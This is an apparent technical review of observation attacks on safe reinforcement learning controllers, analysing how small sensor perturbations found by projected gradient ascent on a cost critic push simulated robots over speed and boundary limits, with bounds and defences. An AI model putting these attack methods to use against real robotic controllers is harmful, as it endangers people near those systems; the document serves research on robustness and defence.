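# Observation perturbations that drive safe reinforcement learning policies into cost violations

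## Constrained policies and the observations they act on

Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller, called the policy, to earn as much reward as it can on a task while keeping a separate running total, the safety cost, under a limit. The policy chooses its actions from observations, which are sensor readings or a perception system's interpretation of them. If the observations are slightly wrong, the policy can exceed the limit while still earning its usual reward.

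Car-Run is a simple example. It is one of 16 simulated robot tasks in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, an open-source benchmark that Gronauer released in 2022. A four-wheeled car earns reward for progress down an avenue, and incurs cost on every step in which it exceeds a speed limit or is outside the avenue's two boundaries. The boundaries are not physical, so the car can drive through them. Suppose the speed limit is 1.5 and a trained policy keeps its speed reading at 1.45. If the reading is 0.1 too low, the car is actually travelling at 1.55 and incurs cost on every step. The violation would not show up as a drop in reward, because the faster car covers more ground and earns more.

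Researchers have attacked policies through their observations since 2017, but for years they measured the damage in lost reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe the early work: Huang's group ran a simple gradient attack on policies that play Atari games, Kos and Song used the policy's value estimates to guide the attack, and Lin's group attacked only some of the time steps. Zhang and colleagues then gave the problem a formal model, still with an adversary that minimises reward. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) measured cost separately in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2023. The two lines of work remain distinct, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*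 (2025) excludes the cost-directed attacks from its comparisons because its own adversary targets reward.

### The constrained decision problem

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward $r$, a cost $c \geq 0$, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 and a distribution over starting states. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its reward return and cost return have the same form:

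$$V_f^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t f_t\right], \qquad f \in \{r, c\}.$$

The task is to find the policy with the highest $V_r^\pi$ among those with $V_c^\pi \leq \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the cost budget (some papers write $d$ or $\eta$). *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training against attacks that build up over time, uses the same definition.

The budget limits the average cost over runs, so a policy can count as safe and still exceed the budget on a particular run. Papers also differ in how they add up the cost. Liu and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.995, while Gronauer sums the cost without discounting over a run of fixed length. For a car that incurs one unit of cost on each of 200 steps, the undiscounted sum is 200 and the discounted sum is about 127.

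The budgets also vary. Gronauer's default for Car-Run is 25 over 500 steps, or violations on 5% of steps. Liu and colleagues allow 5 over 200 steps, which is half that rate. Under either budget, the constraint greatly reduces the reward a policy can earn. When Gronauer trained the car on reward alone, its cost was 19.4 times the limit, roughly 485 in a 500-step run, and the best policy that met the limit earned only 23% as much reward. Much of the available reward can therefore be earned only by tempting policies, which earn more than the best safe policy but exceed the budget.

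The cost critic $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ is a learned function that approximates the total discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The reward critic $Q_r^\pi(s,a)$ does the same for reward. Training moves each critic's estimate towards the cost or reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the estimate that a slowly updated copy of the critic gives for the next state and action. A good cost critic can estimate, for example, how much future cost the car would incur by opening the throttle now, but the estimate can be poor in states that training seldom reached.

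PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm behind most of the policies studied here, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes them more likely, while clipping the incentive to change any action's probability too far in one update. The Lagrangian part attaches a price $\lambda$ to cost and solves

$$\min_{\lambda \geq 0} \; \max_{\pi} \; V_r^\pi - \lambda \left(V_c^\pi - \kappa\right).$$

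The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the policy's cost exceeds the limit, giving cost more weight in the next update, and falls when the cost is below the limit, giving reward more weight. This can make the cost oscillate around the limit, which Gronauer observed with a closely related algorithm. Liu and colleagues therefore set $\lambda$ with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that responds to the current excess, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing. For Car-Run, they trained for 100 rounds of 40,000 simulated steps each. The basic version of the algorithm does not disturb the observations during training, so the policy is not trained to keep more distance from the limit than exact readings require.

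### The Run and Circle tasks

Two Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, Run and Circle, recur throughout this literature. They come in versions for different robots: a car, a quadrotor drone, a four-legged "ant" and a ball. Each version's name combines the robot and the task, as in Car-Run or Drone-Circle.

In the Run tasks, the reward for a step is the distance by which the robot has closed in on a fictitious target, plus a term specific to the robot. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, give the cost with its constants:

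$$c^{\text{Run}} = \min\{1,\; \mathbf{1}[\,|y| > 2\,] + \mathbf{1}[\,\text{speed} > 1.5\,]\}.$$

Here $y$ is the sideways position, and each bracketed condition counts as 1 when true. The cost is capped, so a car that speeds outside the corridor incurs no more cost than one that only speeds.

In the Circle tasks, the robot earns reward for moving clockwise along a circle, but the safe region is a strip narrower than the circle. The cost is 1 whenever $|x| > 6$. *LOCU* (2026), a paper on training under several constraints at once, gives a reward that, apart from scaling and a small robot-specific term, is

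$$r^{\text{Circle}} \propto \frac{y\,v_x - x\,v_y}{1 + \left|\sqrt{x^2+y^2} - R\right|},$$

where $R$ is the circle's radius and $v_x, v_y$ are the velocities. (Liu and colleagues print the numerator with the opposite sign, which would reward driving anticlockwise, although their text also says clockwise.) The numerator grows with speed around the centre, and the denominator shrinks the reward as the robot leaves the circle. The most rewarding path thus runs through forbidden ground on both sides. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) uses an earlier version of the task in which the ant's circle has radius 10 and the safe strip reaches only 3 units either side of the centre. The best safe path there follows straight segments that cut across the circle.

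An observation error can cause a cost violation in both tasks. On Run, an error in the speed is enough. On Circle, the error has to be in the agent's position or motion and make it turn too late.

### What the policy sees and what is true

The definition of a CMDP has the policy act on the state $s$ itself. A real robot acts on an observation of it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the gap with a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and hits a wall because the coordinates are off. They write the error as a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with a perturbed one, $\nu(s)$. At each step:

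$$a \sim \pi(a \mid \nu(s)), \qquad s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s, a).$$

The policy chooses its action from the perturbed observation, but the next state, reward and cost all depend on the true state and the action taken. Under-reporting the car's speed therefore affects the recorded cost only by changing how the car drives. Observation perturbations differ from changes to the robot's mass or the road's friction, which alter $P$, and from tampering with the action after the policy has chosen it.

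The function $\nu$ can represent sensor noise, an error in an upstream vision system or a deliberate attacker. Ordinary models of partial observability handle noise with known probabilities but do not capture the worst case, which Zhang and colleagues wanted to model.

With no restriction on $\nu$ the problem becomes trivial, since an attacker could show the policy anything at all. The common restriction is a perturbation limit $\epsilon$ on each coordinate:

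$$\|\nu(s) - s\|_\infty = \max_i |\nu(s)_i - s_i| \leq \epsilon.$$

The observations that satisfy this form the $\ell_\infty$ ball around $s$, a cube with sides of length $2\epsilon$. Every coordinate may move by the full $\epsilon$ at once, so the same $\epsilon$ allows a larger total disturbance on a robot with more state dimensions. Not counting task-specific readings, the car's state has 7 dimensions and the ant's has 33, so the furthest corner of the cube is about $2.6\epsilon$ from $s$ in Euclidean distance for the car and $5.7\epsilon$ for the ant.

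Random noise within the cube is one thing to test. To find a harmful point on purpose, attackers mostly use projected gradient ascent. They first choose a score $L(u)$ for a candidate observation $u$, for instance the cost critic's value for the action the policy would take on seeing $u$, with the critic still evaluated at the true state: $L(u) = Q_c(s, \pi(u))$. Policy and critic are neural networks, so the gradient of $L$ shows, for every coordinate, whether a small increase or decrease raises the score. The search then repeats

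$$u^{k+1} = \Pi\left(u^k + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L(u^k)\right), \qquad u^0 = s,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the projection $\Pi$ clips each coordinate back to within $\epsilon$ of the truth. In Car-Run one would expect the gradient to be negative in the speed coordinate: a lower reading leads to more throttle, and more throttle to more cost. So the search lowers the reading until it meets the limit.

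Fan and colleagues use this sign-based update with their own score and take 25 steps of $0.05\epsilon$. Twenty steps are enough to move a coordinate from the centre of the cube to its face. They restart the search from the new observation at every control step. Liu and colleagues follow the gradient itself instead of its sign, for up to 200 steps, and report that the search converges within 10 milliseconds. Their published update has a minus sign, which taken literally would lower the score that the attack is meant to maximise. Either search may stop at a local maximum, so a policy that withstands it may still have a weak point elsewhere in the cube.

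### How to read the results

Reward and episode cost (the cost summed over one run) should be reported together, as OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, an earlier benchmark, does in its learning curves. A robot can have a low cost because it barely moves. One of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained for Drone-Run had zero cost and a reward of 0.3, while the undefended policy, trained with the same constraint but without perturbation, earned 346. They mark a policy as failed if its unperturbed reward is below 30% of the undefended one's. A high reward can also come with a high cost. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ on Car-Run, an attack raised the undefended policy's reward from 561 to 625 and its episode cost from 0.16 to 184.

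Episode cost can understate how unsafe a policy is when runs end early, because a drone that crashes stops accumulating cost. Fan and colleagues therefore also report the violation rate per step (total cost over all runs divided by total steps executed) and the share of runs that terminate early. On Drone-Circle, as they raised $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.20, the violation rate rose from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of early terminations from 4% to 94%. A full 300-step run at the lower rate accumulates a cost of about 28, while a run that ends after 100 steps at the higher rate accumulates about 26, so the second drone would look slightly safer by episode cost alone.

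The definition of cost also matters. In Fan and colleagues' experiments in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, only speeding incurs cost. Collisions and leaving the road end the run without adding cost, so a crash can lower the measured cost.

Values of $\epsilon$ are also hard to compare. Many policies normalise their inputs by subtracting a typical value from each coordinate and dividing by its typical spread, but Fan and colleagues apply their limit before this step, in raw coordinates. If a speed reading has a spread of 0.5 and a position reading has a spread of 5, a raw limit of 0.05 becomes 0.1 for the speed and 0.01 for the position after normalisation. The cube of allowed perturbations becomes a box with unequal sides, so no single factor converts a raw $\epsilon$ into a normalised one. Even raw limits mean little without knowing the task. Fan and colleagues use 0.05 to 0.20 on most of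 the Bullet tasks and 0.003 to 0.007 on MetaDrive.

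## Why policies that spend their cost budget are fragile

Liu and colleagues attribute the fragility of constrained policies to the cost budget. They prove that the best safe policy spends its whole budget, so any perturbation that raises its expected cost makes it unsafe. The proof is correct for the policies it covers, but most of the policies they later attacked had spent little or none of their budget, and small perturbations still caused heavy violations. A more likely reason is that these policies operated just inside a speed limit or a boundary, where a small error could take them over it.

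### Every tempting policy is unsafe

A policy is feasible if its expected cost $V_c^\pi$ is no more than the budget $\kappa$. Let $\pi^*$ be the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. A tempting policy is any policy $\pi$ that earns more than $\pi^*$:

$$V_r^\pi > V_r^{\pi^*}.$$

Every tempting policy is infeasible, meaning $V_c^\pi > \kappa$, because it earns more reward than $\pi^*$, which by definition earns the most of all feasible policies.

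Whether a task has tempting policies depends on the budget. If the budget is large enough to make the highest-reward policy feasible, the constraint makes no difference and ordinary reinforcement learning will do. Because costs add up over a run, a budget is certain to admit every policy only if it covers the largest possible discounted total, which is 200 for a step cost of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.995. Liu and colleagues mistakenly write that a budget above the largest cost of a single step is enough. Their own Circle tasks have a step cost of at most 1 and a budget of 5, and still have tempting policies.

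A perturbation that raises the reward of an optimal policy must therefore also make it exceed its cost budget, which is the idea behind the maximum-reward attack. This doesn't hold for a policy that earns less reward than it could within the budget. One of the Car-Run policies that Liu and colleagues trained under attack earned a reward of 506 unperturbed and 553 when attacked, with an average cost of 0.0 both times. The undefended policy earned 561 within the budget, so 553 was possible without exceeding it.

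### Why the best safe policy has no budget left

Suppose that the best safe policy $\pi^*$ cost less than the budget, and let $\pi'$ be a tempting policy. Toss a biased coin at the start of each run. With probability $\alpha$, follow $\pi'$ for the whole run, and otherwise follow $\pi^*$. The expected reward and expected cost of this mixture are weighted averages:

$$V_f^{\text{mix}} = \alpha V_f^{\pi'} + (1-\alpha) V_f^{\pi^*}, \qquad f \in \{r, c\}.$$

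Now choose $\alpha$ so that the expected cost is exactly $\kappa$:

$$\alpha = \frac{\kappa - V_c^{\pi^*}}{V_c^{\pi'} - V_c^{\pi^*}}.$$

For example, suppose the safe policy $\pi^*$ has a cost of 3, the tempting policy has a cost of 25, and the budget is 5. Then $\alpha = 2/22$, so about 9% of runs can follow the tempting policy. If the safe policy's reward is 500 and the tempting policy's is 600, the mixture's reward is about 509. The mixture is feasible and has a higher reward than $\pi^*$, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi^*$ was the best feasible policy. So whenever a tempting policy exists, the best feasible policy has $V_c^{\pi^*} = \kappa$.

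The argument needs a policy that can remember the coin toss. Liu and colleagues provide one by adding an indicator to the policy's input, which takes its value at the start of the run and keeps it. A policy that reacts only to the current state has no such memory, but a standard result about CMDPs gets round this. If $d^\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$, then the policy

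$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\alpha\, d^{\pi'}(s)\, \pi'(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\, d^{\pi^*}(s)\, \pi^*(a \mid s)}{\alpha\, d^{\pi'}(s) + (1-\alpha)\, d^{\pi^*}(s)}$$

visits states and chooses actions with the same discounted frequencies as the mixture, and so has the same expected reward and cost. The result therefore also covers policies without memory, provided they may use any distribution over actions.

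The policies trained in the experiments have less freedom because they are Gaussian. A neural network outputs the average action, and the spread around it does not depend on the state. If the safe policy would brake in some state and the tempting one would accelerate, $\bar\pi$ needs an action distribution with two peaks, but a Gaussian has only one. Liu and colleagues argue that the extra memory is unnecessary in most environments, because the achievable costs form an unbroken range and some policy will have a cost of exactly $\kappa$. But a policy with that cost could still earn less reward than one with a lower cost, so the best Gaussian policy may not use its whole cost budget.

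The budget limits only the average, so the mixture in the example counts as safe even though one run in eleven costs 25, five times the budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by limiting the cost of each action and recalculating that limit at every step from the remaining budget and time. A controller then alters any proposed action that exceeds the limit.

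### Policies with almost no cost fail too

In four of the six tasks tested by Liu and colleagues, the undefended policies had costs far below the limit, so a nearly spent budget does not explain their fragility. The paper's appendix gives the cost limit as 5 in every task. Without perturbation, average episode costs were 0.16 on Car-Run, 0.0 on Drone-Run, 1.30 on Ant-Run and 1.32 on Car-Circle. Only Drone-Circle (4.55) and Ant-Circle (4.47) came close to the limit. Discounting cannot explain the shortfall, because it would make the costs smaller still. Policies outside simulation do sometimes spend most of their budget. Fan and colleagues trained a small robot car with a 5% budget for speed violations, and it broke the speed limit on 4.2% of steps.

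Leaving budget unspent did not protect the other policies. The Drone-Run policy incurred no cost without perturbations, but the maximum-cost attack, which steers a policy towards the actions that its cost critic gives the highest cost estimates, raised its cost to 79 in runs of 100 steps. The Car-Run policy's cost of 184 was for runs of 200 steps.

The reason is probably the shape of the cost, which jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as the car passes the speed limit. The reward rises steadily with speed, so training favours a speed just under the limit. Under attack, the Car-Run policy earned only 11% more reward than usual, which suggests that the car was only slightly faster, but it was over the limit for most of the run. When Liu and colleagues instead drew random perturbations uniformly from the allowed cube, without searching for harmful ones, the average cost still rose to 16.7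 on Car-Run and 20.5 on Drone-Run, three to four times the budget.

Being close to the cost budget is different from driving close to the speed limit, although either puts a policy "on the safety boundary". The mixing proof concerns only the budget. In the coin-toss example, ten runs in eleven follow the safe policy, which could be driving well below the limit. The Car-Run policy had used 3% of its budget but was probably driving very close to the limit. It also had little to gain from using the rest, because driving at 2 instead of 1.5 for five steps would add less than 1% to the distance covered in 200 steps.

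### How much cost an attack can add

Liu and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the damage. These depend on how sharply the policy reacts to its observation, which they measure with a Lipschitz constant $L$:

$$D_{\text{TV}}\left[\pi(\cdot \mid s'),\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\right] \leq L\, \|s' - s\|.$$

Here $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. With $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, a perturbation can change the probability of any set of actions by at most 5 percentage points. Let $C_m$ be the largest cost of a single step, and let $p_s$ be the probability that the riskiest action available in state $s$ leads to an unsafe state on the next step.

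The simpler bound is for an attacker who perturbs one observation, in state $s$, and then leaves the policy alone. The expected future cost from $s$ rises by at most

$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The factor $2L\epsilon$ bounds the total change in the action probabilities. The bracketed term bounds the harm that any action could do, which in the worst case is an immediate violation with probability $p_s$ followed by the maximum cost at every later step. With $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $C_m = 1$ and $p_s = 1$, the bound is $0.1 \times (1 + 99) = 10$.

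For an attacker who perturbs every observation, let $\Delta$ be the largest value of this one-step bound over all states. A feasible policy's cost is then at most

$$\kappa + \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With the same values, $\Delta$ is 10 and the added cost is $10 \times 100 \times 20.8 = 20{,}800$. But a policy that incurs the maximum cost on every step has a discounted cost of only 100, so the bound is uninformative here. The added term falls below 100 only when $L\epsilon$ is below about 0.0025. For $\epsilon = 0.05$, $L$ must be below 0.05, which means two observations one unit apart lead to almost the same distribution of actions. The car would have to drive nearly identically at speeds of 1 and 2, although the limit lies between them. At the discount factor of 0.995 used in the experiments, the threshold for $L\epsilon$ halves to about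 0.00125.

Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because it shrinks to $\kappa$ when $L$ or $\epsilon$ goes to zero. Away from zero it is very loose, and a simpler argument improves on it. Run the perturbed and unperturbed policies side by side from the same starting state. As long as they remain in the same state, it is possible to match their random draws so that they choose different actions with probability at most $L\epsilon$ per step. Until the first difference their costs are equal, and afterwards the perturbed run costs at most $C_m$ more per step. Summing over the run gives

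$$\text{added cost} \leq \frac{L\epsilon\, C_m}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma L\epsilon)},$$

which is 84 in the example and can never exceed 100. Even this bound limits the added cost to 5 only if $L\epsilon$ is about 0.0005. A policy without randomness is worse off still. Two different fixed actions have a total variation distance of 1 however similar they are, so no finite $L$ exists unless the policy ignores its observation altogether.

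Liu and colleagues read the $p_s$ term as a reason for policies to keep their distance from unsafe states, which is sensible advice that the bounds hardly support. In the example, lowering $p_s$ from 1 to 0 in every state reduces $\Delta$ from 10 to 9.9, and reduces the added cost in the episode bound by the same 1%. The episode bound also uses the largest $p_s$ over all states, including those the policy never visits. In Car-Run, some state outside the corridor must have a $p_s$ of 1, so driving more slowly does not change the bound.

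### Evidence that slower driving helps

Experiments give better support for keeping a distance. Fan and colleagues attacked Car-Run policies trained with FOCOPS, the algorithm from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, which in this case produced slower cars. Without perturbation, these policies had rewards of 721 to 794, which is 7% to 15% below the undefended PPO-Lagrangian policy's 853. The slower cars withstood larger errors, but only up to a point. Their cost under attack was zero at every $\epsilon$ up to 0.10, where the undefended policy's cost was 58.5. At $\epsilon = 0.20$ their cost was 29 to 68 in runs of up to 300 steps, while the undefended policy's was 257.

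The zero costs depend partly on the attack. Fan and colleagues used an attack without access to the policy's critics, and at $\epsilon = 0.05$ it raised even the undefended policy's cost to only 1.9. Under a version that uses the policy's own gradients, the FOCOPS policies again had zero cost up to $\epsilon = 0.10$. Liu and colleagues, whose attack uses the cost critic, found that FOCOPS policies had an average cost of 27 at $\epsilon = 0.05$, far less than 184 but well over a budget of 5.

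Their appendix has results for several other algorithms on Car-Run, all without defences and with $\epsilon = 0.05$. CVPO is another constrained algorithm, and SAC-Lagrangian adds a bonus for varied actions, whose weight is called the temperature. Reward on Car-Run comes mostly from progress along the avenue, so it roughly measures speed.

| Training algorithm | Unperturbed reward | Unperturbed cost | Cost under maximum-cost attack |
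|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 561 | 0.16 | 184 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, temperature 0.1 | 545 | 0.32 | 168 |
| CVPO | 530 | 0.02 | 23 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, temperature 0.01 | 521 | 0.19 | 73 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, temperature 0.001 | 516 | 0.47 | 90 |
| FOCOPS | 509 | 0.00 | 27 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, temperature 0.0001 | 435 | 0.00 | 42 |

All seven policies have unperturbed costs below 0.5, so they would look about equally safe in a test without perturbation. Under attack, their costs range from 23 to 184, and the two fastest policies have by far the highest. Among the other five, cost does not rise consistently with speed. CVPO earns more reward than four of the others but has the lowest cost under attack, so speed alone cannot explain the differences. The algorithms may also produce policies that differ in how sharply they react to their observations.

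On Car-Circle, being slower helped less. The FOCOPS policy earned about a third less reward than PPO-Lagrangian (304 against 447) and had no cost when unperturbed. The maximum-cost attack still raised its cost to 31, not far below the 39 for PPO-Lagrangian. A cleaner test of the margin would be to train a single algorithm with speed limits of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, attack each policy in the same way, and count how often it exceeds 1.5.

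### Tighter budgets and earlier penalties

Training with a smaller budget than the one that applies would give some slack to a policy like the one on Drone-Circle, whose cost of 4.55 is close to the limit. It might change nothing for Car-Run, where the policy's cost of 0.16 already satisfies even a budget of 1. In PPO-Lagrangian, the budget affects training only through the multiplier $\lambda$, which sets how heavily cost is penalized. At a speed of 1.49 the cost is zero, so a larger $\lambda$ adds no penalty. Training pushes the policy to slow down only to the extent that randomness in its own actions sometimes carries the car over the speed limit.

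Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars that it could not observe. The pillars stood in roughly the same place each time, so the arm could learn where they were from the penalties. With a penalty only for collisions, the arm passed 9.6 mm from the nearest pillar on average. It reached the target without a collision in 92.5% of runs when the pillars had the 30 mm radius used in training, but in only 9.5% when their radius was 55 mm.

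Hao then raised the collision penalty, which made the arm safer under training conditions but did not reliably give it a margin. At 25 times the original penalty, the clearance was practically unchanged at 9.9 mm. At 50 times, it was 17.3 mm, and the share of runs with a collision at the training radius fell from 6.5% to 1.0%. However, only two of the ten policies trained with this penalty still succeeded in at least half of their runs with the largest pillars.

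A penalty that starts before contact worked much better. For each pillar, Hao added a penalty proportional to

$$\left(\frac{d_{\text{safe}} - d}{d_{\text{safe}}}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } 0 \leq d < d_{\text{safe}},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the pillar's surface and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is 80 mm. The clearance rose to 47.9 mm, and the arm succeeded in 89.4% of runs with the largest pillars. Its path was about 19% longer, and it missed some of the farthest targets. At the training radius, its success rate did not differ significantly from that of the arm with only a collision penalty, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the benefit.

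This experiment changed the obstacles, not the observations, but a constant error in the arm's position reading should have a similar effect, because a 10 mm error can bring the arm 10 mm closer to a pillar. An attacker who chooses a new error at every step could do more harm. Hao suggests combining a Lagrangian method with a cost that depends on clearance, but did not try it. The equivalent penalty for Car-Run would start at a speed of, say, 1.3 and grow towards 1.5.

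The term "barrier" can also refer to a penalty on the budget, which has a different effect. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, add a penalty that grows as the expected total cost approaches its limit. If $g$ is the expected cost minus the limit, the penalty is

$$\varphi_\tau(g) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) \quad \text{for } g \leq -\frac{1}{\tau^2},$$

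and beyond that point it continues as a straight line with slope $\tau$. The slope acts as the price of cost. With $\tau = 10$, it is 0.01 when the policy is 10 units below the limit, 1 when it is 0.1 below, and 10 from 0.01 below onwards. Training therefore meets resistance before the policy breaks the limit, which should reduce the oscillation that Lagrangian methods suffer from.

In four locomotion tasks with speed limits, the policies that Yang and colleagues trained stayed within their cost budgets but used 94% to 97% of them. The "Hopper" robot, for example, had an average cost of 239 against a limit of 250. The method makes training steadier, but its penalty does not depend on how far the robot is from its speed limit at any moment, and the main paper reports no test with perturbed observations. Liu and colleagues did not vary the budget in their experiments, so it remains unclear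 how much protection a tighter one would give. Xu and colleagues keep the same budget but apply it to an estimate of the cost under attack.

Another way to create a margin is to reward the policy for staying where it has more safe actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) studies policies that must never enter a failure state and that receive a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread their choices over the available actions. If a state has $n$ actions from which the agent can still avoid failure, the entropy of a safe policy there is at most $\ln n$. This maximum is 1.39 with four safe actions and 1.10 next to a cliff, where only three are safe. The policy therefore earns a smaller bonus near the cliff and tends to stay away from it. Raising the temperature, which is the weight on the bonus, makes the path longer and moves it further from the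 edge. In the paper's experiments, this made policies more robust to action noise.

The SAC-Lagrangian results show no such benefit against perturbed observations. On both Car-Run and Car-Circle, the highest temperature gave the highest cost under the maximum-cost attack, and Liu and colleagues conclude that more entropy does not make the policy more robust. The two findings are compatible because Massiani and colleagues forbid failure or penalise it heavily, which leaves fewer acceptable actions near the edge. Under a cost budget, unsafe actions incur cost but remain available, so the entropy bonus gives the car much less reason to stay clear of the limit.

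## A formal model: constrained decisions with an attacker on the observations

A policy is robustly safe if its expected cost stays within the budget under every attacker that respects the perturbation limit. An exact check is possible for a small problem and a fixed policy, because the attacker then faces an ordinary decision problem. The attackers that researchers use on neural-network policies only approximate this check and can miss violations. Finding the best robustly safe policy is harder than checking a given one.

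### The robust constrained problem

The model that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, in which the policy acts on $\nu(s)$ while the world moves on from $s$, is called the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It limits the attacker $\nu$ to a set $B(s)$ of allowed observations for each true state, such as the cube of perturbations up to $\epsilon$. Together, policy and attacker behave like a single policy, written $\pi \circ \nu$, with its own reward return $V_r^{\pi \circ \nu}$ and, once the model includes a cost, its own cost return $V_c^{\pi \circ \nu}$. The robust constrained problem is then

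$$\max_{\pi} \; V_r^{\pi \circ \nu} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi \circ \nu'} \leq \kappa \;\text{ for every allowed attacker } \nu'.$$

The objective also needs an attacker $\nu$, and researchers choose it differently. Zhang and colleagues, whose model has no cost, measure a policy's reward under the attacker that lowers it the most. Liu and colleagues use the same symbol for the attacker in the objective and in the constraint, and during training they measure both returns under whichever attacker is perturbing the observations. One could also measure the reward without an attack, which would suit systems that rarely face one. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies uncertain dynamics instead of false observations. It gives the reward and each constraint a separate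 worst case, so the reward and the cost may be computed under different dynamics, even though the real system can have only one of them.

This choice can change which policy ranks highest. The Car-Run policy earned a reward of 553 under attack, up from its usual 506, but the increase counts only if the objective measures reward under that attack.

### The attacker's own decision problem

With the policy fixed, the attacker's position is simple. At each step it sees the true state $s$ and chooses a false observation $\hat s$ from $B(s)$. The policy's reaction to $\hat s$ then becomes part of the environment, and the next state has probability

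$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

If the attacker wants to maximise the cost that the policy incurs, the attacker's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process in which each action is a false observation. Zhang and colleagues proved this for an attacker who minimises reward, and Liu and colleagues adapted the proof to attackers who maximise cost or reward.

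By standard theory, then, some deterministic attacker that uses only the current state is optimal from every starting state, even compared with attackers that randomise or use earlier steps. This holds because the policy has no memory either. Against a policy with memory, the attacker's state must also include the contents of that memory.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker who knows the environment and the policy can compute the best attack in polynomial time, and that one who knows neither can learn it from a polynomial number of interactions. These results cover finite problems and some with linear structure. For a robot with continuous readings and a neural-network policy, the best attack has to be approximated.

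### Computing the worst-case cost

Let $V(s)$ be any guess at the future cost from state $s$ under the worst attack. Liu and colleagues define an operator that improves the guess:

$$(\mathcal{T}_c^* V)(s) = \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[c(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

For each false observation, the update adds the immediate cost to the discounted estimate of future cost from the next state, averaging over the policy's possible actions and the states they lead to. It then keeps the largest average across the false observations.

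The operator is a contraction, so it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $D$ in any state. For each false observation, the operator adds the same immediate cost to $\gamma$ times an average of the guessed costs, so the two results differ by at most $\gamma D$. Taking the maximum over false observations cannot increase that difference. Applying the operator repeatedly therefore leads from any starting guess to a single fixed point, the worst-case cost. The error falls tenfold in about 22 rounds when $\gamma = 0.9$, and in about 460 rounds when $\gamma = 0.995$, the value used in the experiments.

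Suppose a delivery robot starts at a gate on a slope. In the charging bay above the gate, a clamp holds the robot and it incurs no further cost. In the traffic lane below the gate, every step incurs a cost of 1. The attacker may report any of these three places as the robot's position, but the report has no effect once the robot is in the bay.

| Reported position | Robot's action | Result at the gate | Result in the lane |
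|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Low power | Reaches the bay, cost 0 | Cannot climb and stays, cost 1 |
| Lane | Full power | Hits the bay wall and stops there, cost 1 | Reaches the bay, cost 1 |
| Bay | Motor off | Rolls back into the lane, cost 0 | Stays, cost 1 |

With correct reports, the robot drives from the gate into the bay, so its clean cost is 0. From the lane it is 1.

For the worst case, take $\gamma = 0.9$ and start with a guess of 0 everywhere. After one round, both the gate and the lane have a value of 1: at the gate, the most harmful report is "lane", which causes a collision. After two rounds the lane is at 1.9, since the attacker can keep the robot there for another step, and the gate is still at 1. In the third round, letting the robot roll back into the lane is worth $0.9 \times 1.9 = 1.71$, more than the collision. The values settle at

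$$V(\text{lane}) = 1 + 0.9\,V(\text{lane}) = 10, \qquad V(\text{gate}) = 0.9 \times 10 = 9.$$

The worst-case attacker reports "bay" both at the gate and in the lane. With a budget of 5, the policy is safe when unattacked but not robustly safe.

### The implemented attacker assumes that the attack will stop

Liu and colleagues state that a policy that stays within the cost budget under the maximum-cost attacker is safe against every attacker with the same perturbation limit. This is true under their first definition of the maximum-cost attacker, as the one that causes the highest possible total cost. However, the attacker they implement picks the observation whose resulting action scores highest on $Q_c^\pi$, the cost critic of the unattacked policy. This critic estimates future costs as if every later observation will be correct.

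In the robot example, a perfect critic assigns a cost of 1 to full power at the gate and only 0.9 to switching the motor off, because a robot with correct readings would leave the lane after one step. The implemented attacker therefore reports "lane" and causes a single collision, so the policy's cost is 1. This is well within the budget of 5, although another attacker can raise the cost to 9.

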